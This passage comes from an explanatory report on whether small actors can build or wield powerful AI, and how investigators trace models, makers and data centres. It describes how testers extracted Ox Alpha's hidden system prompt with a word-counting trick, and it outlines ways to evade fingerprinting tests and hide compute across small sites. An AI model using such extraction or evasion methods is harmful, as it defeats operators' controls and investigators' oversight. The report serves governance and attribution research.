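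The surveys would look very different today, partly because of what they left out. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they explicitly aimed at AGI. They did so because there were too many to examine individually and researchers disagreed about whether the method could lead to general intelligence. Deep learning has since produced every leading general-purpose model. Projects now differ far more in compute than in staff. Training GPT-5 took several thousand times as many operations as the five hobbyists' fine-tuning. Chinese developers, who had five of the 72 projects, now hold a leading position among open-weight models. The finding about governments has changed least, since no publicly known state project matches the leading companies.

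### Why the leaders are hard to catch

One reason to think that only large actors can build powerful AI is the cost of pretraining, which is already hundreds of millions of dollars for 10^26 FLOP. Another is electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 homes use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

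Small developers also find it hard to keep an advantage. Kryś and colleagues point out that if a small laboratory discovers a cheaper way to train models, the largest companies can usually adopt it quickly and apply it to far more chips. DeepSeek, for example, published its methods, so its richer rivals could read them too.

Running a strong model also takes resources. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which anyone may download, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the software project vLLM specifies at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run it, and a configuration by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more. Mozilla's report on open models describes K3 as open but not runnable by most who hold it. In that report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the best open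 model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A school or small charity that wants to keep its data on its own machines has to accept a considerably weaker model.

This argument holds better for running a model for millions of people than for running it once. A group could rent eight chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. Even at $10 per chip-hour, five times the rate assumed earlier for an older chip, eight would cost $80 an hour, so $20,000 would pay for about ten days, which is enough for many tasks. When Epoch AI had GLM 5.3 turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, each attack cost roughly $1,000. A small group might therefore be able to do one harmful thing with K3 without the company-scale resources needed to serve it to a million users.

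### The lone hacker

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how large a project would have to be to build the first AI far beyond human ability. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, he thought other routes to superintelligence, such as improving human organisations, would probably need a big project, but the size was less clear for AI. If researchers had already published most of the necessary insights, and a small team could put them together or supply the last one, the successful project might be quite small, or even a single hacker.

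Bostrom distinguished between the people who work on a project and those who control it. One ministry may control a project with a thousand engineers, while a small team may answer to nobody. He also noted that a government could probably monitor a very large project but would struggle to trace a small one that was secret from the start. If a lone hacker could realistically build a powerful AI, the most dangerous projects might be the hardest to find.

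The scenario depends on an AI improving quickly. Bostrom thought that an AI able to improve itself might get so far ahead of its rivals that its owners would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination. A post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, highlighted a graph in the book in which a system that starts small improves much faster than the rest of the world and soon becomes vastly better at writing software.

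The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom in Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so it will fall behind unless its lead is big enough to make up for the difference in size. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it the output of a $10 trillion economy, about an eighth of the world's at the time. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

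Another participant, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could win without matching the world economy, either by controlling a few strategic parts of it, such as armies, or by stealing wealth faster than others created it. Christiano answered that a firm that suddenly grew rich was more likely to have its property seized than to seize other people's. He conceded that if AI research abruptly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

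Large companies now have the advantage under Christiano's arithmetic. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter would need only a 250-fold increase to reach $10 trillion a year. A sudden jump in productivity, if it happened, would help a company of that size much more than it would help a hacker. Bostrom's condition has been partly met, though not in the form his scenario emphasised. Small teams have not been able to build the strongest models from published insights, but they can download finished models that companies have published. A lone hacker can therefore have a strong system today, though rarely the strongest, and the companies that own the strongest systems can use them to keep ahead.

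### Following at a lower price

Reaching a given level of AI ability takes less computation and money every year. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than two years later, DeepSeek used less than a sixth as much to train a model that matched GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o. The price of using models has fallen even further. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that GPT-4-level performance went from $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

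Followers save money partly because someone else has paid for the discoveries. They distill the leader's models, copy techniques the leader has already shown to work, buy similar training tasks more cheaply, read blog posts and, in some cases, steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these methods.

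The second figure is much less certain than the first because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had not followed. Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to measure how much a follower has borrowed. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in an independent British test of hacking ability, and also in mathematics. This pattern might be a sign of distillation, which can pass on a stronger model's answers without all of its ability. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that distillation from Claude played a part but puts more weight on K3's size.

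A small developer that depends entirely on copying stays behind the leader, even if copying costs it little, because nobody can copy a discovery before someone makes it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first scored as well as the open one does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

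The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. It performed about as well as a Claude model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models.

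These figures could be too high or too low. Some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer than the scores suggest. In July, thezvi put K3 about six months behind, while Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put the gap at three to five months. Researchers can compare only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released. The gap in ability can also widen while the lag stays the same length, because four months' progress now includes more than it did in 2024. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen.

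Mozilla's figures suggest the opposite. Its researchers used estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. They estimate that open models are now 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year, but this seems doubtful because part of their faster progress comes from following closed models.

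Nearly all the strong open-weight models come from well-funded companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases since Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, from makers including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Amazon joined them with Ergo, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* says costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails. Non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI publish more, including their training data and code, but their models are weaker.

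Small actors therefore have powerful models that they did not build. A student who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has a system about three months behind the best on the market, though Moonshot made all the decisions behind it and provided nearly all the money. It is close to true that only large actors can train a leading model from scratch, but a government that watched only those actors would miss nearly everyone able to use powerful models.

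This access depends on decisions that small actors don't control. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time. If the main publishers all stopped releasing weights, the models people had already downloaded would fall steadily further behind.

### Training across scattered computers

A group of small actors might avoid this dependence by pooling their computers to train their own model. Until recently this was impractical, because the chips in a training run exchange so much data that they needed very fast connections inside one building. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that this often cuts the data exchanged by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

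Distributed and decentralised training differ in who coordinates the chips, though people often treat them as one thing. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in several places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central body coordinates them. The same technical advances help with both, but the two kinds of training favour different actors. Large companies can use distributed training to get around electricity shortages at any one site, which would strengthen their lead. Decentralised training could let people with no data centre take part.

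By 2025, two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. While training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The startups' models did worse on benchmarks than others of the same size, but the startups mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Later projects have been larger. Rahman describes one from 2026, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, still a small fraction of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

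Volunteers can gather a large amount of hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which people lent their home computers for medical research, had 280,000 graphics chips and passed 10^18 operations per second. If a network that fast could train a model at full efficiency, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months and 10^26 in just over three years. Kryś and colleagues caution that training is a very different workload, so it would take longer in practice.

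Some small teams are working on the memory problem, since a home computer can't hold a large model. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) divide a model into blocks and have each computer train just one. On a small text-prediction test, their best model had an error score of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for a model trained in the normal way. In simulations of slow and unreliable connections, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the computers' updates arrived in time. The models were tiny by current standards, so the results are early evidence that the idea works, but little evidence on whether it could compete.

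Decentralised training still takes money. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the startups behind it had raised about $145 million by 2025, so the best-known community projects rely on investors. Rahman estimates that developers using scattered hardware could reach the lower compute thresholds in some laws and proposals at a price a small firm could afford, but that reaching 10^26 FLOP would still cost billions of dollars.

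If decentralised training became competitive, it would weaken the link between size and control as well as the link between size and ability. A government can order a company to shut down a data centre, and even someone running a downloaded model on a large scale usually needs a cloud company's chips, which gives the authorities a point at which to intervene. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might have no such point, because computers could leave and others could replace them without stopping the training. They found no network that had reached this stage by 2025, though some developers had stated it as a goal.

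## What a model reveals about its maker

On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter without a maker's name. Many programmers thought it was DeepSeek's next model, V4, which Chinese media expected as early as April. It had processed more than a trillion tokens by 18 March, when the phone maker Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as Baptista reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* (2026).

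Shortly before the announcement, Baptista (2026) reported in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* why people suspected DeepSeek and why one tester had doubts.

| Clue | Why people drew a conclusion from it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: about a trillion parameters, and a context window (the text a model can handle at once) of up to a million tokens | They matched rumours about V4 | Misleading |
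| Knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data end: May 2025 | DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same date | Misleading |
| Self-description: a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese | It fitted DeepSeek | True, but it fitted Xiaomi equally well |
| Reasoning style | The engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought it probably the strongest signal | Misleading |
| Handling of tokens | Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmarks, saw differences from DeepSeek's existing models | Correct |

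Dewhurst argued that reasoning style is hard to disguise because it reflects how a developer trained the model. That may be true, but two developers can train in similar ways. Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, is a former DeepSeek researcher, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. Either fact might explain the resemblance, though nobody has shown that it does. Ozkul's evidence was better, but it only ruled out DeepSeek and gave no reason to suspect Xiaomi.

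Style led people to the wrong company in March, but similar clues had worked a month earlier. Pony Alpha appeared on 6 February, and according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), people first guessed it was DeepSeek V4, a Grok model or a version of Claude. Then users found that certain prompts made it call itself GLM, the name of Z.ai's model family. Its style resembled that of earlier GLM models, and Z.ai had already announced GLM-5 for around the Spring Festival. Some people also noticed that 2026 is the Year of the Horse. After five days, Z.ai confirmed that the model was GLM-5.

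Other companies have also launched models anonymously on OpenRouter. Owl Alpha came from Meituan, a large Chinese technology group. American developers did the same earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first appeared as Quasar Alpha, and a Grok model first appeared as Sherlock Alpha.

Z.ai released Ox Alpha in August with hidden instructions about how to identify itself. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a marketing firm's blog post, describes how testers recovered the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before a conversation. They asked how many words the previous message contained, and the model copied out the hidden message to count them. The prompt told the model to identify itself strictly as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. A model's account of its origin may therefore be whatever its operator chose. It can also be an accident of training, because a model trained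 on another model's answers may pick up that model's name.

DEJAN also compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of known models by compressing the texts together. A compression program stores repeated phrases only once, so two texts that share many phrases take up less space compressed together than separately. The test correctly favoured GLM. But like reasoning style, it measures how similar texts are, and the Hunter Alpha case had shown that similarity can have more than one cause.

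A model's design is also an unreliable guide to who built it. After Z.ai published Ox Alpha, Raschka described its architecture in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Of the model's attention layers, which relate each token to the others, 34 use a method from Moonshot AI's Kimi models and 11 use DeepSeek's methods. Another component follows DeepSeek V4, and the rest is largely a smaller version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Chinese developers publish their designs and borrow from one another, so an investigator who recognised one component might have named any of the three companies.

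### Counting tokens

In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) tested the model's tokenizer because developers rarely change theirs and can't easily hide it. A model's API normally reports how many tokens each request used. That total includes the hidden instructions, so davedean compared pairs of prompts. If "hello" uses 2,014 tokens and "hello elephant" uses 2,018, then "elephant" takes four tokens, which rules out every tokenizer that stores the word whole.

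davedean did this with 17 pieces of text, including Russian and Chinese phrases, a web address, emoji and the control markers that particular model families use. Pony Alpha's counts matched the GLM-4 tokenizer on 16 of the 17. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 on 10 each. Six of the 17 were useless for telling the four apart, since every tokenizer gave the same count. The most informative were a run of fifteen digits and a marker peculiar to GLM, on which only GLM-4 agreed with Pony Alpha.

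The one mismatch was a string of three emoji, which took seven tokens instead of GLM-4's nine. davedean thought this meant the tokenizer had been slightly updated, and so that the model was new rather than a retrained old one. davedean was right about the model, but a tester who expected it to come from another company could have counted the same mismatch as evidence against GLM.

In August, two analyses of the tokenizer used by Ox Alpha, an AI coding model, pointed to different companies. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reported that a programmer who posts as unclecode had sent the model nine test requests and compared its responses with those of known models. Six of the nine matched GLM-5.3, including all four token counts. No other developer's closest model matched more than two of the four. Someone else thought the tokenizer behaved like cl100k_base, which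 OpenAI created, and Constantin reported an analysis that favoured Microsoft's MAI models. An announcement from Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, showed that unclecode had identified the right company.

unclecode had claimed less than that, warning that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because one laboratory can serve two models with the same software. Another tester sent Ox Alpha a deliberately faulty request, and the error message exposed details of the servers that led to Z.ai. Evidence of this sort concerns whoever runs the model, who need not be whoever trained it.

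Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model normally keeps its tokenizer. If a small firm had fine-tuned GLM-4 and posted the result as Pony Alpha, davedean's test would probably have given much the same counts and wrongly pointed to Z.ai as the maker.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that wants to recognise its model later can plant a watermark, a deliberate signal in the model's weights or behaviour. It might train the model to answer a secret nonsense question with a particular phrase. Anyone who gets that phrase from a supposedly new model has good reason to suspect it is a copy. A watermark works only if the developer added it before losing control of the weights, and fine-tuning can weaken it, as Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) note in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

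A fingerprint, by contrast, arises in ordinary training without anyone planting it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) divides fingerprints by the access they require. A white-box fingerprint uses the model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes, while a black-box fingerprint uses only its answers. An investigator who has downloaded a model, or seized the computer that holds it, can use both kinds. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, outsiders could reach it only through an online service, so they had to rely on its answers.

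Having the weights file helps expose crude forgeries. A Hugging Face account offered a set of weights as a checkpoint, or saved intermediate state, of Anthropic's next Mythos model. According to Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới*, people found they could regenerate the numbers from the file names, so the weights were probably random.

A more everyday use of black-box fingerprints is checking that a service provides the model it advertises. Many customers reach models through resellers, and Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, cites audits in which a substantial share of commercial services did not match the original developer's model. Bruckner's fingerprint needs only single-token answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for numbers at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they recall. Across 16 commercial services, they detected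 all 155 substitutions that a seller would have a financial reason to make and raised no false alarms when the model was genuine.

The security firm Netcraft found impostor websites that used Ox Alpha's name and appeared only to pass users' questions on to the free model. The sites failed when Ox Alpha's service was disrupted at the time of Z.ai's announcement. Only the model's maker was entitled to have them removed, and until then it could not ask without giving up its anonymity. An investigator who learns that an attacker used a service called Claude, or Ox Alpha, should therefore check which model was behind the name.

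Checking a known model against its own fingerprint is easier than finding the ancestor of a modified one, because fine-tuning changes a model's answers. Two black-box tests are designed to establish lineage despite these changes.

### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić and his co-authors start from an imaginary dispute. Company A releases a model, and startup B fine-tunes it, gives it a new name and claims to have trained it from scratch. A tester can send prompts to B's model but knows nothing about how B made it.

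The tester sends both models the same short random prompts and compares only the first token of each answer. The prompts must not have an obvious continuation. Nearly every model would follow "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there would mean nothing. With *T* prompts, the similarity between B's model and A's is

μ = (prompts on which both give the same next token) ÷ *T*

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester also measures how often B's model agrees with several control models, which have similar abilities but are certainly not its ancestors. A's model must agree with B's significantly more often than every control does. Each added control is another chance of error, so the test becomes stricter. With *m* controls, the tester ranks the *p*-values (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) from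 smallest to largest, and the *k*-th must be no greater than 0.05 ÷ (*m* − *k* + 1).

Suppose that there are 1,000 prompts and ten controls, that B's model agrees with A's on 40% of the prompts, and that it agrees with the closest control on 30%. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 4.7

A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 700,000 trials, so the tester reports descent. If the closest control agreed on 38%, *z* would be only 0.9, too low to report descent. With 10,000 prompts, the same 38% and 40% would give a *z* of 2.9, which is high enough.

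More prompts can make the test less reliable, because they make small similarities statistically significant, and a small similarity may come from shared training data instead of descent. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, precision (the share of reported parents that were correct) was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts. It fell as they added prompts, while recall (the share of true descendants that the test found) rose. With 3,000 prompts, they reached 90 to 95% precision and 80 to 90% recall on over 600 models from Hugging Face.

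These were small models, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. The true parent was the closest match for 93% of the descendants in one set of models and 89% in the other. A descendant therefore usually stays closer to its parent than to other models, though this assumption is weakest after heavy retraining. It can also mislead when two firms independently train medical models on similar data, because the models may give similar answers about medicine without either being a copy.

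The method also assumes that the controls are a fair baseline. When the researchers cut the controls to four chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the set of general-purpose models. It fell below 10% in the more varied set, which included models for medicine and programming, because any two programming models look related when compared with general-purpose controls.

### Inherited mistakes

Stemma, a test by Zhang, Safronov and Martin, looks for wrong answers that a model has inherited. It is named after stemmatics, the method scholars use to work out which manuscript descends from which. They look for shared errors, since scribes copy a text's mistakes along with the text.

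To build a fingerprint of the source model, the tester takes 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, and asks each one four times with the options in different positions. A question qualifies if the source picks the same wrong answer in more than half of the four orders and, on average, scores it higher than the alternatives. An unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must also pick that answer less than half the time. The tester ranks the remaining questions, favouring those where the source's wrong answer is firm and the unrelated model rarely gives it, and keeps the best 40.

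The suspect model then answers the 40 questions, again in four orders, giving 160 answers. Its score is the share of those answers that repeat the source's mistake. In one illustration with 40 selected questions, the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B made the same choice as its parent on 39, and an unrelated model matched that parent on 10. With 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to distinguish related from unrelated models comes from choosing good questions.

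Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven families, each with a base model and seven versions that developers had fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled. They compared 14 source models with all the others, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones.

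That is 86 of the 98 related pairs, with at most six false alarms. So few false alarms give only a rough estimate of the error rate, and the true rate on different models could well be double. The researchers also set the threshold using the scores of these same pairs, whereas an investigator would have to set one in advance.

The researchers retested the next-token method on the same models, and it found only 19.4% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. Most of the trouble came from chat formatting. An online chat service wraps each question in extra text, which changes the next token even if the model underneath is identical. When the researchers sent plain text to every model, the next-token method found 81.6% of related pairs and Stemma found 89.8%. The next-token method was slightly better at ranking pairs across all thresholds. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the next-token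 method, because the researchers used the bare agreement rate and left out the control models. But outsiders usually can't remove a service's chat formatting, so Stemma's resistance to it is a practical advantage.

Building a Stemma fingerprint requires the score that the source model gives to each possible answer. Anyone can get these scores from an open-weight model, but for a closed model, the developer would probably have to build the fingerprint or hand over the scores. The next-token test needs only answers from both models, so an outsider could in principle run it on a closed model that is on sale.

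### Fifty candidates

Suppose that investigators find an unknown model on a hacked server and have fingerprints of 50 possible sources, of which exactly one is the true source. At Stemma's published rates, they can expect 0.878 true matches and 49 × 0.01 = 0.49 false ones. The share of matches that are correct is

0.878 ÷ (0.878 + 0.49) ≈ 64%

Only 64% of the matches would therefore be correct, even though the test wrongly matches just one unrelated pair in a hundred. In the researchers' own set of pairs, about 93% of matches were correct (86 correct and six false), because one pair in eight was related there, compared with one in fifty here. A match that is 64% likely to be correct might be enough for investigators to decide whom to question next, but how much confidence they need depends on what they intend to do.

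Shortening the list of candidates can improve the figure. If a tokenizer test left five candidates, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.04, and about 96% of matches would be correct. This is probably too optimistic, since the five would share a tokenizer and might well be related, which would make them harder to tell apart than models picked at random. Adding a second lineage test has a similar problem. If its errors were independent of Stemma's, a pair that both tests flagged would almost certainly be related, but two unrelated models trained on much the same text may produce a false match on both tests.

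If the true source isn't on the list, every match is false, and 50 unrelated candidates still produce an average of 0.5 matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If investigators think the source is equally likely to be on the list or missing from it, they can expect only about 47% of matches to be correct.

A missing source can also lead to a match that is nearly right. If the unknown model descends from an unpublished version of GLM and the list contains only published ones, one of those may be much closer to it than anything else on the list. Nikolić and colleagues' test for several candidates picks the closest and checks that it is significantly closer than the rest, so it would name that published version as the parent, which is the right family but the wrong ancestor. This error matters if only a few people had access to the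 unpublished version.

Finding no match is also informative. At Stemma's rates, the chance of no match is about 7% when the source is on the list and about 60% when it isn't. Investigators who began with even odds should then be about 89% confident that the source isn't on the list. The model might come from a developer they had overlooked, or someone might have trained it from random weights. Training a strong model from random weights is expensive, so a strong model with no match is some evidence of a large actor. But someone who knew about the tests could equally have taken steps to defeat them.

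### Makers who know about the test

Neither team's results cover someone who tries to evade detection. Nikolić and colleagues assume the customiser doesn't know the tester's prompts or controls, and they leave evasion to future work. Zhang and colleagues assume the provider may know the general method but not the selected questions, and doesn't alter the model or the service to avoid detection.

These are reasonable assumptions about a startup that has quietly ignored a licence, but not about an intelligence service. Stemma's questions come from a public exam collection, so an evader could train the model to answer such questions differently. More simply, it could add a filter that recognises exam questions and sends them to an unrelated model. It could counter the next-token test by adding a little randomness to the first word of each answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest private question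 sets, which would make evasion harder, but a filter could still catch anything that looks like a multiple-choice exam.

Model size also affects both tests in ways that have not been tested. The largest model in the Stemma experiments had 14 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. Larger models make fewer mistakes on exam questions, so there are fewer wrong answers to inherit, though harder questions might make up for this. Zhang and colleagues regard a high score as statistical evidence and advise against using it as the only basis for an attribution or a legal claim.

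### Descent from a model and the identity of its maker

Even a perfect lineage test would show only which model another was derived from, not who made the derived model. Zhang and colleagues treat Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated, which is correct for their purposes, although the same company made both. Their family for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B includes versions from the software company Red Hat, the AI firm Arcee and other Hugging Face accounts. A perfect test would trace all of these to Meta's model but would not distinguish an established company's version from one made by a single person with a rented chip.

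If a developer distills a DeepSeek model (the teacher) by training a Mistral model on its answers, Zhang and colleagues classify the result as a descendant of Mistral. Their success rate therefore doesn't show whether Stemma could trace a model to its teacher, as would be needed for the distillation that Anthropic alleges against MiniMax.

Investigators also can't tell from a match whether the maker is large or small. If the five people who robbed a bank had fine-tuned a foreign company's model to do it, their model would trace back to that company, as would one that a foreign ministry built from the same weights. A ministry rich enough to train its own model might still prefer someone else's, because investigators tracing the model's lineage would arrive at a company that had nothing to do with the attack.

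A model's lineage reveals more about its maker when fewer people had the parent model's weights. Millions of people could have started from a published model. If a company never released the parent, the maker must be the company itself, a partner with access, an insider or a thief. A fingerprint that identifies the parent can then narrow the search almost to one organisation. But the company may be the only one able to run the test, and reporting a match would mean admitting that its weights had got out or that its own staff were involved.

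## What buildings, accounts and records reveal about the maker

Identifying a model does not establish who trained it or who runs it, but investigators can follow other traces. Training requires chips, housed in a building with a large supply of electricity. Copying a rival's model through its online service requires paid accounts. Most projects also create paperwork and involve people who might talk. Some of these traces lead mainly to large makers, and a careful small group can avoid nearly all of them.

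### Estimating power from cooling equipment

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat gives a rough measure of the computing inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses this. Its researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements, social media or local records, and then buy satellite images of it. They look for a combination of features that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on each. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the count into a capacity for removing heat. Then

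power of the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers then estimate the whole site's power by multiplying the result by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document.

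Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where the researchers had other estimates to compare, the model's figures were 77% to 118% of them. These comparisons probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers had tuned it on some of the same reference data. Further analysis suggests that about four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The larger errors come from misreading the image. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

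A site's power capacity alone doesn't show how much computing it can do. Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site holds from what its owner was buying a few months earlier. It expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW and 81,000. That is about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Google and 480 for Huawei. An analyst who estimated Horinger's power from its fans alone and assumed that it held Google's chips would overestimate its computing capacity by about three-quarters.

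### Checking what companies announce

Analysts can also use satellite images to check a company's statements about its own site. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's project did this for two data centres.

The first was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the region's largest builder of data centres, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there, and an image from the previous day shows disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, though an image from 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations. Khazna may have made progress in between, or meant something unusual by "steel structures". But the metal supports were only nearing completion in an image from August, so the analyst seems right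 that the announcement was premature. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

The other site was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Its cooling equipment implied a power of 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the published figure of 300 MW but too wide a range to confirm it. Counting turbines gave a more precise result. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

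In both cases the analyst already knew where the site was and who owned it. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because many of the buildings look generic. Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American, and many sites below 100 MW are missing.

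### How small a site can be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examines the size at which detection methods stop working. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the time each site would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, at the speed and 25% utilisation assumed earlier for Nvidia's H800.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows outside | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
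|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | Many cooling units, generators and a substation | under 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | about 15 months |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | nearly 13 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | over 120 years |

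Training a leading model in one place within a few months therefore requires a site that satellites can usually pick out. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which a program identified every data centre above that power and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

A steady load of 10 MW is large enough for a utility company to notice in its electricity records, though cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills use as much. A load of 0.1 MW looks like that of any of millions of mid-sized businesses.

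A developer could divide a large project among many small sites, if the distributed training methods described earlier work well enough. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, which they think is too little power to reveal a secret data centre. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so the same computing would need roughly 2.3 MW two years later. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of buildings.

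The five bank robbers don't need to hide anything from a satellite. Their $20,000 buys about 10,000 chip-hours, or four days on 100 chips, rented from a data centre that may be on public maps.

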